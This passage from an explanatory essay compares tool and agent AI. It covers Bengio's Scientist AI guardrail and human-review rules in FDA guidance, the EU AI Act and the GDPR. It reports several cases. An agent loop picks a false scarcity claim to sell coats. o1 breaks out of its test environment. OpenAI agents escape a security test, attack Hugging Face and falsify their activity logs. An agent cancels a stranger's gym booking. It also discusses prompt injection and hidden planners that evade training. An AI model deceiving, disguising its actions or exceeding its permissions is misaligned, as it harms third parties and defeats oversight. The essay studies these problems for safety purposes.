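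Drexler accepted the premise for fast decisions such as missile defence and trading, but not for long-term strategy. He expected senior decision makers to keep their authority because an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, from which a leader in a hurry can choose quickly. They will probably keep formal authority, but a leader who picks from an AI system's list in seconds isn't checking the options much.

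### The technical argument for agents

Gwern's more original claim is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do anything a tool can by taking no action except to communicate, so the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. This argument is sound for the best possible systems, but a company with a fixed budget might still get more from a tool. Gwern concedes that agents can be harder to build and need much more computation to train.

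Part of the advantage comes from choosing what to compute. A system can concentrate on the important parts of an input and work longer on hard problems. The reasoning models that spread in 2025 do this, and they are much better at mathematics and programming than models that answer immediately. Gwern counts choosing how long to work on a problem as an action, but it doesn't require any preference about the outside world and gives the system no new way to affect people.

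Letting a system choose its data can help even more. Suppose it has to find the point on a scale where "safe" turns into "unsafe", to within a thousandth of the scale's length. With randomly chosen examples, it needs on the order of 1,000. If it asks about the midpoint of the remaining range each time, it needs only 10, because each answer halves the range.

Language models are partial evidence against this premise. They acquired most of their broad knowledge by predicting a huge collection of existing text that they didn't choose. Passive learning has worked better than Gwern's argument suggests it should. But Gwern also points out a weakness of this kind of learning. Experts avoid the most catastrophic mistakes, so records of their work contain few examples of them. A tool trained on those records may be harmless in routine use but make serious errors in other situations.

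The last advantage Gwern attributes to agents is the ability to experiment. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, first learned to predict moves from human games, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Developers have trained language models in a similar way, first to predict text and then to solve problems by trial and error. By 2026 this second stage was standard for the strongest models, as one would expect from Gwern's argument.

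*Aren't AIs just tools?* recounts how o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, took initiative that nobody had asked for when it broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. *If Anyone Builds It* presents this as part of a general tendency for AI to act more like an agent as developers train it to be more effective.

But a system can experiment on a Go board or in an isolated computer without permission to act anywhere else. Karnofsky proposed letting a tool collect data in a short list of safe ways and having it describe any further data it needed. He added that developers could remove human review from particular steps once those steps had proved reliable. Gwern could fairly reply that this is how a tool gradually becomes an agent. The technical argument gives developers a good reason to train systems through action, but a weaker reason to let the finished system take consequential actions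 without approval.

### How a predictor becomes an agent

A short program can turn a pure predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, carrying out the best one and adding the result to the record. At each step it chooses the action *a* that maximises

P(goal | everything observed so far, *a*).

Suppose a shop wants to sell 100 coats by Friday and connects a predictor to its website and mailing list. The predictor gives these estimates:

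| Action | Chance of selling all the coats | Chance of selling them all without misleading anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% | 10% |
| Email past customers | 45% | 45% |
| Falsely announce that only three coats are left | 70% | 0% |

If the goal is only to sell the coats, the program publishes the false announcement, even though the predictor has given only accurate information and doesn't have the goal of selling coats. If customers stopped believing such announcements, the predictor would lower its 70% estimate based on the sales record, and the program would try something else. The combined system therefore passes the causal test for agency.

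Putting a person between the estimates and the website turns the system back into Karnofsky's tool. The separation between making estimates and acting on them lets programmers build a tool, but it also makes the tool easy to convert into an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that users could convert Scientist AI this way, even by accident. They propose having another copy of the predictor assess each question and answer, and withholding the answer if the risk of harm is too high. They also say that technical measures can't solve the problem without laws and international agreements.

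Today's coding agents run on a similar loop, in which a program requests the next step from a language model, runs that step, and includes the output in its next request. The model isn't a pure predictor, though, because its developers have also trained it to complete tasks. Gwern had considered the danger of tools containing planners mostly theoretical until GPT-3, an early language model trained only to predict text, turned out to be able to imitate agents.

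### Keeping tools useful in a market for agents

Laws can counter the economic pressure by requiring every competitor to keep human approval. Drexler notes that in biomedical research, for example, laws and institutional rules already require human oversight, so a system that removed it would leave part of the required work undone. Gwern grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though the pressure to adopt them would remain.

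Liability affects whether human review saves a company money. Suppose 1% of a system's decisions are wrong, and a reviewer who costs $5 per decision catches 60% of the errors. For every 1,000 decisions, the company spends $5,000 to prevent six errors, or about $833 each. Keeping the reviewer saves money only if the company would have to pay more than that for each error. If its customers bear the losses, the company saves money by removing the reviewer, even when each error costs them far more than $833.

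Neither approach ensures that the reviewer pays attention. Gwern cites signs that the demands of American drone warfare were turning human overseers into rubber stamps. A company that keeps a reviewer only to satisfy the law has an incentive to make the review quick.

Answers are enough for some uses. A reader who wants to understand a foreign letter needs only a translation, and a chemist choosing which compounds to test may need only a ranked list. Giving such a system more power to act would add little. These uses can still have side effects. For example, traffic can get worse if enough drivers follow the same directions.

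A tool can also supervise agents that other people build. In an April 2026 interview, published as *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (Wiblin, 2026), Bengio granted that the world is "demanding and building" agents with goals. He said he could have explained his proposal better, because he had concentrated on predictors without goals. His short-term answer was to use such a predictor as a guardrail. To block a dangerous action, a company needs only an honest estimate of the harm the action could cause, and the system that makes the estimate needs no goals.

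In the longer term, Bengio wants to build an agent from the predictor, using much the same loop as the coat shop. The program would use the predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, as in the table's last column. He believes he can extend the predictor's mathematical safety guarantees to such an agent. This would meet the demand for agents but would give up the original idea of leaving action to people.

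The guardrail proposal also depends on Gwern being wrong about intelligence. Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find a way around it. If training through action keeps producing smarter systems, a predictor trained without it could fall behind. Bengio argues that a system trained to find the true causes of events might reason better than current models. Wiblin asked him why, in that case, AI companies weren't investing in the idea. Bengio said they didn't really understand it, partly because he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept them focused on small improvements to their existing methods. His organisation, LawZero, had raised about $35 million, but training a predictor on the scale of the leading models would cost billions.

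## Scientist AI: a predictor trained without a stake in outcomes

In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a predictor without goals that would estimate how likely statements are to be true. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal that June, is trying to build it. LawZero hopes to train a system that never acquires a goal, unlike a counterfactual oracle, which has a goal that its designers try to make harmless.

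In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues described a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. They expected people to use the system to speed up research, check the actions of AI agents, and build more capable AI safely. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues supplied the mathematics, mostly for the component that makes estimates, which they call the Predictor.

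### Recording who said what

People write to persuade, flatter and deceive as well as to inform, and a language model that imitates them may pick up their drives. Contextualisation is meant to prevent this. Before training, a program would turn every document into records of factual observations and communication acts. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a particular source said something at a particular time and place.

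Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that declares its product safe. The record is evidence that the company said so. Whether the product is safe is a separate question, which the Predictor has to answer by considering how likely the company would be to say this in either case. Suppose 80% of similar products are safe, and companies call their products safe 95% of the time when they are and 90% of the time when they aren't. The company's statement raises the probability only to

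0.8 × 0.95 ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.90) = 81%.

The same statement from a laboratory that passes 95% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones would raise it to 97%.

Repeating a claim has much less influence on a model trained this way. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to say so too, while a model trained on contextualised records would mainly learn more about the people who say it. The method can also handle text that is neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", because the record "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" does have a truth value. Moral claims are likewise treated as statements that someone made, and Bengio and colleagues don't promise that the Predictor will converge on moral truth.

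Contextualisation may also help against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. A sentence telling the system to ignore its previous instructions would become a record that somebody wrote those words, so LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* predicts that familiar tricks will become less effective. That seems plausible for a system that has never learned to follow instructions, but contextualisation doesn't protect against an attacker who corrupts the sorting program itself.

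The 2026 paper lists what the sorting program must do but doesn't provide one. The Predictor treats factual observations as certain, so if the program files a faulty measurement as a fact, no amount of contrary testimony will remove it. The rule is therefore to record almost everything as a communication act. But the Predictor would then have very few plain facts about history, politics and much of medicine, even though users would ask it for them.

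### Estimating and explaining

The Predictor takes a statement and a context and returns a probability. In LawZero's example, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the answer is 0.05. Training aims at the Bayesian posterior

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

where y is the statement, x is the context, D_n is the dataset of n records, and P_0 is the prior, meaning the probabilities assigned before seeing any data. The prior covers a very wide range of theories about how the world works and favours those with short descriptions. Each theory then gains or loses weight according to how well it explains the records. If two theories end up with equal weight, and one gives a new drug a 90% chance of working while the other gives it 20%, the posterior answer is 55%. A human scientist would want to run an experiment to find out which theory is right. Fornasiere and colleagues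 say that Scientist AI would have no drive to do so and would simply average the two.

Bengio and colleagues call such an answer honest because it is calculated without considering its effects. It can still be wrong if the records are poor. Computing it exactly is impossible, so the Predictor is a neural network that approximates it. The training objective reaches zero only when the network matches the posterior on every question.

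The most important approximation errors are confident ones. At one setting of the paper's definition, the Predictor fails if it assigns a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior probability is below 90%. Bengio and colleagues prove that such failures become rare with enough training, but they assume that the Predictor converges on the posterior for the questions people ask, and most of the difficulty is in meeting that assumption.

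A second network, the Explainer, proposes hidden causes. Suppose workers at a factory fall ill and a manager asks whether they will recover within a week. The Explainer proposes that the water is contaminated. The Predictor assigns this a probability of 30%, and recovery a probability of 20% if the water is contaminated and 90% if it isn't. The combined probability of recovery is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 69%, and the manager can see the reasoning. When a record contains someone's claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among the possible causes. This trains the Predictor to judge facts even in subjects where the data contain only testimony.

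Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the Explainer, the component that proposes explanations, doesn't have to be neutral because the Predictor evaluates whatever it proposes, much as a mathematician can check a stranger's proof before accepting it. But the Explainer could still mislead through its choice of which causes to mention. If the Predictor's probabilities were perfectly consistent, this choice wouldn't matter, since averaging over whether the water was contaminated would give the same answer as averaging over any other possible cause. Real networks are not perfectly consistent, so the choice can shift the answer. Training has to penalise inconsistency enough to keep that shift small.

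### Training without feedback from the world

In consequence-invariant training, the downstream effects of a system's outputs never influence which version of the system is selected. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and rewarding answers because human raters like them, since a rater's approval is an effect of the answer.

Developers can break the rule without reinforcement learning. They normally save several versions of a network during training, called checkpoints, and pick one to release. In the earlier bank-run example, a developer who tested two checkpoints on real customers and kept the more accurate one would end up with the checkpoint whose announcements cause runs. Under consequence-invariant training, the developer may compare the two only on records collected beforehand.

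The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Training may penalise it for forecasting them badly but not for causing them. Developers may also add the observed results of its answers to a later Predictor's dataset as ordinary records. Companies would find the rule against penalising the Predictor for consequences hard to follow, since it also prevents them from offering customers two versions and keeping the more popular one.

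Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if it gives the same answers after we swap possible futures that share the same past and that the prior treats as equally likely, and relabel the questions to match.

Their example is a counter that moves one step left or right each turn along a number line. If the Predictor publishes a chance between 25% and 75% of a step to the right, that becomes the actual chance, so a Predictor with a goal could steer the counter while remaining perfectly accurate. But because left and right are mirror images here, a consequence-invariant Predictor that gives a step to the right 75% at position −3 must give it 25% at position +3. It can't drive the counter towards +5, because that would require forecasting 75% at both positions. It could still drive the counter towards 0, which is its own mirror image.

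Few outcomes that people care about have such a mirror image. A company's success and its bankruptcy differ in many ways besides the direction of its share price, so the mathematical condition may offer little protection against a Predictor that affects which one happens. In such cases the protection comes from the ban on feedback. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relation between the ban and the condition for future work, and they admit that outsiders would find it hard to test whether a system meets the condition.

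### When the system stays silent

A Predictor with no goals will answer a poisoner as readily as a doctor, so ordinary code around it, called the scaffold, controls what is released. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% probability. Before releasing that number, the scaffold checks how likely a designated harm would be if the user saw it. That estimate is 30%, so the user receives only "noprediction".

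The guardrail compares the harm expected from answering with the harm expected from silence. If p₁ is the probability of harm after the answer and p₀ the probability after silence, the scaffold withholds the answer when

ln(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)) ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. Each term on the left is the log-odds of harm. If an answer would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 3%, the log-odds rise from −4.60 to −3.48, an increase of about 1.12. The scaffold withholds the answer if the threshold is 1 and releases it if the threshold is 1.5.

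For rare harms, this rule depends on how many times an answer multiplies the risk. An answer that raises the risk from one in a million to three in a million increases the log-odds by 1.10, so a scaffold with a threshold of 1 blocks it. An answer that raises the risk from 50% to 70% increases the log-odds by only 0.85, so the scaffold releases it, although it adds far more expected harm. Bengio and colleagues replace probabilities very close to 0 or 1 with a fixed limit, which would let the scaffold release the first answer. They don't address the second case, for which designers would probably want a separate limit on the absolute increase in risk.

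Answers that each look harmless can also raise the probability of harm substantially when combined. Ten answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.5 would all stay under a threshold of 1, but if the increases accumulate, they raise the probability from 1% to 60%. The 2026 paper therefore sets a second limit, A_safe, for the whole period of use. It suggests either dividing this limit among the answers or keeping a running total, but does not choose between them.

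The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is safe. That is reasonable for the toxin question, but not when a doctor urgently needs to know which antidote to give. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis. When the guardrail checks an agent's actions instead of answers, designers have to supply a safe default action, because an autopilot, for example, can't just stop flying the plane.

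When a forecast affects the outcome it predicts, more than one forecast can be correct, and the system needs a way to choose which to release. In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true if released. The Predictor estimates what would happen after the release of each number, and the scaffold chooses among them. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggested forecasting what would happen if the AI had no effect. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues suggested choosing without regard to consequences, such as by picking the forecast that commits least about the future. The July paper allows the scaffold to pick the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, which would be 10% in this example.

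This is better for the bank, but the system as a whole is now steering events. Bengio and colleagues accept this as long as the criterion is written in code that auditors can inspect. The approach also relies on accurate answers to "what would happen if the system said q?", and Fornasiere and colleagues call ensuring that accuracy an open problem.

### The chance of training a dangerous Predictor

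The guardrail's estimates of harm come from a Predictor too. If training happened to produce one that understated certain risks, the guardrail would wave through exactly the answers it should stop. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, it raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than A_safe compared with a system that never answers. Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces one:

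P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Developers initialize a network at random before training it. The possible starting networks can be grouped into narrow bands by loss, which measures how far a network's answers are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction of any band.

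If at most one network in a billion is dangerous in every band, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the fraction by a billion, the upper bound would be 1, so the theorem would not limit the risk.

The proof takes a weighted average over loss bands. Suppose training leaves the Predictor in a high-loss band 30% of the time and a low-loss band 70% of the time. The dangerous fraction is at most one in a million in each band, so the weighted average is also at most one in a million. The same reasoning applies at every training step, so the theorem covers partly trained Predictors as well as finished ones.

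The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to misjudge 100 dangerous turns for each of 100 users before such harm occurred. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10 to the power of −20,000. They stress that the number is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

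But the assumption of independence is doubtful, because a single blind spot, such as failing to recognise emotional dependence as a harm, could produce all 10,000 errors at once. If one Predictor in 100 had that blind spot, one in 100 would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Their estimate of how rare dangerous Predictors are can collapse if the harmful errors barely affect the loss, so they require training to give real weight to questions about harm. That helps, but if such questions carry 1% of the weight and a Predictor is wrong on one in 1,000 of them, those errors affect only one part in 100,000 of the total weight.

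Another difficulty is that the theorem also requires dangerous networks to be rare in the low-loss bands, among the vanishingly few random networks that happen to predict well. A typical random network is almost certainly too incompetent to pursue a harmful goal, but this is little reason to expect the same of the few that predict well.

The argument that C_bad is small rests on consequence-invariance. If nothing in the training signal depends on real-world effects, training can favour dangerous Predictors only by accident, for example because they are easier to reach. That is a good reason to expect a smaller problem than with reinforcement learning, but it doesn't quantify C_bad.

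| What Bengio and colleagues prove | What the result depends on |
|---|---|
| A dangerous Predictor has probability at most C_bad × R_shell | Some finite C_bad exists; the limit is useful only if the product is small |
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | A prior that treats the swapped futures alike |
| Confident errors become rare with enough training | The Predictor converges on the posterior for the questions people ask |
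| With unlimited computing, the guarded Predictor becomes as safe as the exact posterior | The same convergence, and an exact posterior that is itself safe behind the guardrail |

Nobody can calculate C_bad or R_shell directly. Researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would show that R_shell isn't small, but it might not be small even if they found none.

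### Risks outside the theorem

The theorem concerns only goals that arise inside the Predictor. It doesn't cover people who misuse honest answers, attackers who craft questions to fool the system, agents that someone builds on top of it, or several Predictors that interact. It also excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing. If an engineer asks whether a dam will hold, and the records contain no dam on similar ground, the Predictor could give a badly wrong answer that could kill people, without being dangerous in the theorem's sense.

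To limit misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version might need only two restrictions. Users could ask only factual questions, and they couldn't ask about the behaviour of agents, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. The second restriction would also block questions about how patients, voters or customers will behave, which are among the most useful ones a forecaster could answer.

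Someone also has to define harm for the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of it that a powerful optimiser couldn't exploit would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human values. They argue that their definition can be imperfect because it only tells the guardrail what to look for, and no part of the system is trying to get around it. This holds for the Predictor's own answers if the Predictor has no goals, but not when the guardrail is checking proposals from an agent that has goals.

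### Hidden goals and unspoken knowledge

A network trained only to predict could still develop an internal planner with a goal that nobody rewarded. The planner might behave well during training and pursue its goal only afterwards. There is some evidence that models could detect whether they are being trained. LawZero lists among its publications a study of whether language models can detect dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, and discusses the possibility of "training awareness".

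Bengio and colleagues reply that their training never rewards a planner for its effects on the world, and that the Predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next. The lack of memory may help less than it seems, because a network can behave consistently across thousands of questions by applying the same learned rule to each. Their main reply is that the theorem covers harmful errors whether they come from a planner or from bad luck. This is correct, but it makes the argument depend entirely on R_shell and C_bad.

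A closely related problem, eliciting latent knowledge, arises because a network may contain information that its answers leave out, much as an experienced nurse can sense that a patient is getting worse without being able to explain how they know. Scientist AI addresses this by making the reasoning explicit. The Explainer has to state the causes it relies on, the Predictor has to give each a probability, and training penalises conclusions that don't follow from them. A planner would then either show up in the explanations or have to distort the probabilities consistently, which raises the loss.

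Bengio and colleagues accept that this works only for knowledge that can be put into words. If the Predictor detects some risks by patterns too subtle to describe, its explanations could be honest but leave out important information. A second, independently trained Predictor might miss the same things if it learned from the same records.

Some commenters on the 2025 paper thought it distinguished too sharply between agents and predictors. They pointed out that a program that rates chess moves by quality is a classifier, but becomes a chess player when someone treats its top-rated move as a decision. Defenders replied with an argument much like the causal test for agency. They said an agent would change its recommendation if people planned to do the opposite, while an honest predictor would give the same answer, leaving aside predictions that affect whether they come true.

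The defenders have the stronger argument about the Predictor, but the critics are right about the finished product. If a laboratory asks Scientist AI which of many plans would cure a cancer and then carries out the top-rated one, that plan has been selected by a powerful search for results. It could include steps that nobody would have approved separately, such as building an agent to run the project. Training can't remove that risk, so the guardrail and the people who read the plan have to catch such steps.

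### Whether a predictor can learn enough without acting

Another criticism is that a system can't learn cause and effect by watching. People who carry umbrellas are more likely to get wet shoes, but the umbrellas don't make their shoes wet. An observer who can't intervene may never distinguish such correlations from causes, and some critics conclude that Scientist AI will always trail systems that can experiment.

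However, the records describe many interventions by people. In medical trials, engineering tests and laboratory experiments, someone changed something and recorded what happened. People also write about causes directly, and are often right. A Predictor could learn a lot of causal structure from this material, though less in fields where few people have run experiments.

Bengio and colleagues would leave experiments on new questions to the scaffold or a human team, which can choose a test, carry it out, and give the result to the Predictor as evidence. The Predictor can help choose the test. If one theory gives the drug a 90% chance of working and the other 20%, a trial of the drug would help decide between them, while a test on which both theories predict the same result would not. The design forbids training the Predictor to pick tests for their effects on the world.

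How much ability this approach sacrifices, if any, is still unknown. Bengio and colleagues argue that contextualised records contain everything that ordinary training text does and more, so a good Predictor could in principle match a language model that uses the same data and computing power. They call this an engineering requirement that nobody has yet verified. If the Predictor falls short, LawZero would need more computing power than its competitors to reach the same ability, which matters a great deal for a guardrail meant to keep up with their agents.

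### What LawZero has built

So far Scientist AI is mainly a theory. The 2026 paper reports no experiments. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues said the work was under way and that they planned to test each component at increasing scales. In July the chip maker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said it would use to train and evaluate core components. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

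The first product will be a guardrail for other companies' models. In The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, a LawZero staff member imagines working with AI companies such as Cohere to build the method into their existing systems. This would be much cheaper than training a large Predictor from scratch, but part of the safety argument would no longer apply, because R_shell describes networks that start out random and a commercial language model has already been trained to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues say that the Predictor should not start from such a model. They do see value in retraining one with their objective and contextualised data as an experiment, to test whether the method makes models more honest or better at reasoning.

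### A machine in the approver's place

As a guardrail, Scientist AI would decide whether to block an action, a job that other designs give to a human approver. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes a system that would "watch, judge, and block" the models a company already runs. People would decide in advance which harms count and how much risk to accept, and the system would then judge each action. This would avoid the delay of human review, but no person would look at the particular action before it happens.

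In Lu and Bengio's design, software controls can send a decision about a risky proposal to a human. They can also allow the proposal, add restrictions, request a new plan or switch to a safe fallback. For example, if an agent proposes installing a software patch, the Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole. The controls then compare these estimates with preset limits.

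The results depend heavily on whether the guardrail blocks actions itself or refers them to a person. Suppose agents propose 100,000 actions, of which 200 are dangerous, and the guardrail flags 1,000, including 180 of the dangerous ones. If it blocks everything it flags, 20 dangerous actions go through and the company loses 820 harmless ones. If it instead sends the flagged actions to a reviewer who catches 60% of the dangerous ones, the reviewer stops 108 and approves 72, so 92 dangerous actions go through. A reviewer who checked all 100,000 actions at the same catch rate would let through only 80. But hardly anyone could keep up that rate when only one action in 500 is dangerous, compared with nearly one in five of the flagged actions.

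Lu and Bengio recount an ordinary incident that shows the kind of action a guardrail might catch. An Australian man asked his AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue. The man immediately asked it to undo the change, but it couldn't. Nobody had considered the request consequential, so a rule requiring approval only for listed actions might have missed it. A predictor that estimated the harm to other people could have stopped the cancellation, as could a proper permission check in the booking system.

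A guardrail can assess only the information it receives. Lu and Bengio also describe how OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents had worked out how to make their activity records show one command when they had run another, and about 7% of the agents investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. Even a perfectly honest Predictor would have estimated the risk of the recorded command, not the one the agent had run. Lu and Bengio therefore want separate software to verify what an agent is doing, and monitoring that the agent can't detect or alter.

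## Human review as a legal requirement in the United States and Europe

A law that requires a person to make a decision has to specify what that person must be able to do, or a company could comply by having someone approve every output without checking it. The United States exempts some medical software from regulation if a professional can check the basis of its advice. The European Union requires makers of risky AI systems to design those systems so that people can override them, and it gives individuals the right not to be subject to certain decisions made by machines alone. None of these rules depends on whether a system has goals.

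### The American exemption for clinical software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can count as one. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains the four criteria. An exempt product must meet all of them:

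1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory instruments or body sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis, a test result or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

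The first two criteria concern the type of data the software handles. Software that analyses a stream of readings from a glucose monitor is a device because the stream counts as a pattern, whereas a single laboratory glucose result counts as medical information. The third criterion excludes any product that advises patients directly.

The fourth criterion comes closest to defining human review. The FDA recommends that the maker state the product's purpose and intended patients, list the information it needs, and explain in plain language how the algorithm works and how well it performed in testing. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and flag any that are missing. A doctor could then notice, for example, that the developers tested the software only on people under 65, or that the software had no recent kidney test result for the patient.

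These conditions apply to what the maker intends and supplies. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can follow the explanation, but it sets no minimum rate at which users must catch errors. A product can probably stay exempt even if busy doctors accept its suggestions without reading the reasons.

A product that fails a criterion is still legal, but it counts as a device, and the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. Under American law, software makers can therefore either enable a professional to check each recommendation or accept FDA oversight of the product.

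### What changed in January 2026

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that named a single treatment instead of a list of options failed the third criterion. The law firm Covington points out that this rule was hard to apply when only one option made clinical sense. The FDA has kept its reading of the statute but now says it won't enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, software may suggest one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

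A doctor has to choose from a list but can accept a single suggestion with one click. Still, if a developer pads the list with poor options, the doctor has more to read and the check is no better. The change seems sensible, though it makes the doctor's check depend more on the fourth criterion. Covington notes that the FDA has not explained how developers should decide that only one option is appropriate.

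The FDA also moved its restriction on time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. This changes little in practice, because software for urgent decisions still counts as a device. The reasoning is better, because an urgent recommendation can still be a recommendation, but the doctor is unlikely to have time to review its basis. The FDA still doesn't say where "time-critical" begins. In one of its examples, software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble can avoid enforcement, but the same software is a device if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

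The fourth criterion now also covers automation bias. The FDA says that this bias increases when people have to act urgently, so it considers how automated the software is and how quickly the doctor must decide. These factors do not account for time pressure from a heavy workload, which is common. A doctor with a week to make a decision but 200 other cases in the queue may have no more time for each one than a doctor in an emergency.

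### A kidney-failure list and a sepsis alarm

Two of the FDA's examples show how the criteria work. One product lists treatments for a patient with kidney failure. The other sounds an alarm when a patient's records suggest a life-threatening condition such as sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection.

| Criterion | Kidney-failure treatment list | Sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Met: uses the diagnosis, test results and demographics | Met: uses information from the patient's records |
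| 2. Medical information | Met | Met |
| 3. Recommends without directing | Met: offers several options | Not met: gives a specific diagnostic output |
| 4. Basis open to independent review | Met: shows the guideline, how the patient fits it and what data are missing | Not met: supports a time-critical decision |
| Result | Exempt | Regulated device |

A doctor makes the final decision in both cases, since the alarm does not give treatment itself, but the law recognises independent review only in the first. This distinction is reasonable, because a nurse who stops to examine the basis of a sepsis alarm may lose time that the patient needs. Testing the alarm thoroughly before hospitals use it is likely to protect patients better than asking staff to question it at the bedside.

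A program can also count as a medical device solely because it leaves out information. The FDA describes two programs for non-urgent use that rank drugs by searching a database of clinical studies, one for cancer and one for depression. The cancer program is exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression program does neither, so it is a device. Its maker could probably win the exemption by adding both features, even if no doctor opened the reports.

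### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 is the main human oversight requirement in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Under it, makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and border control.

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. In any particular case, they must be free to ignore, override or reverse the output, or not to use the system. They must be able to halt it safely with a stop button or similar control. The system's maker must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name, especially when the system gives recommendations for people to act on.

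Some of these measures are built into the product, and others are for the organisation that uses it. Under Article 26, that organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The American criteria don't address authority, perhaps because doctors usually have it, though a junior bank clerk may not.

The provision on automation bias is weaker than it looks. A maker might try to satisfy it with a training slide or an on-screen warning, but people who know about a bias can still have it. Trials have found that wrong AI advice can mislead even experienced doctors.

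Under most of Article 14, too, overseers have the power to intervene but don't have to approve each output before it takes effect. If a hiring system rejects an applicant and the overseer does nothing, the rejection can stand under Article 14.

The exception is remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

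Suppose a system produces 100 false matches and each reviewer catches 60% of them. One reviewer would miss 40. If two reviewers make independent mistakes, the second would miss 40% of those 40, leaving 16. But people tend to be fooled by the same faces. If the second reviewer catches only a quarter of the matches that the first one missed, 30 get through. The requirement to verify separately helps because a reviewer who can see a colleague's approval is less likely to check carefully. Two reviewers also reject more correct matches. If each wrongly rejects 4% of them, independently, the pair rejects nearly 8%.

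EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from the second check where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. This is a large exception because these authorities are among the most likely to use the technology, and their mistakes can lead to a wrongful arrest.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. Another law firm, VdA, gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI that is built into products or serves as a safety component.

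### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people in the EU the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refused loan is a typical example.

An organisation may automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes this necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

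Under these exceptions, a person may review the decision only after it is made, and only if someone asks. Suppose a lender's program wrongly refuses 50 applicants and one in five of them asks for a review. Even a perfect reviewer could correct only 10 of the errors. Review on request costs much less than requiring human approval before every decision, but the share of errors it catches can't be higher than the share of wrongly refused applicants who ask for it.

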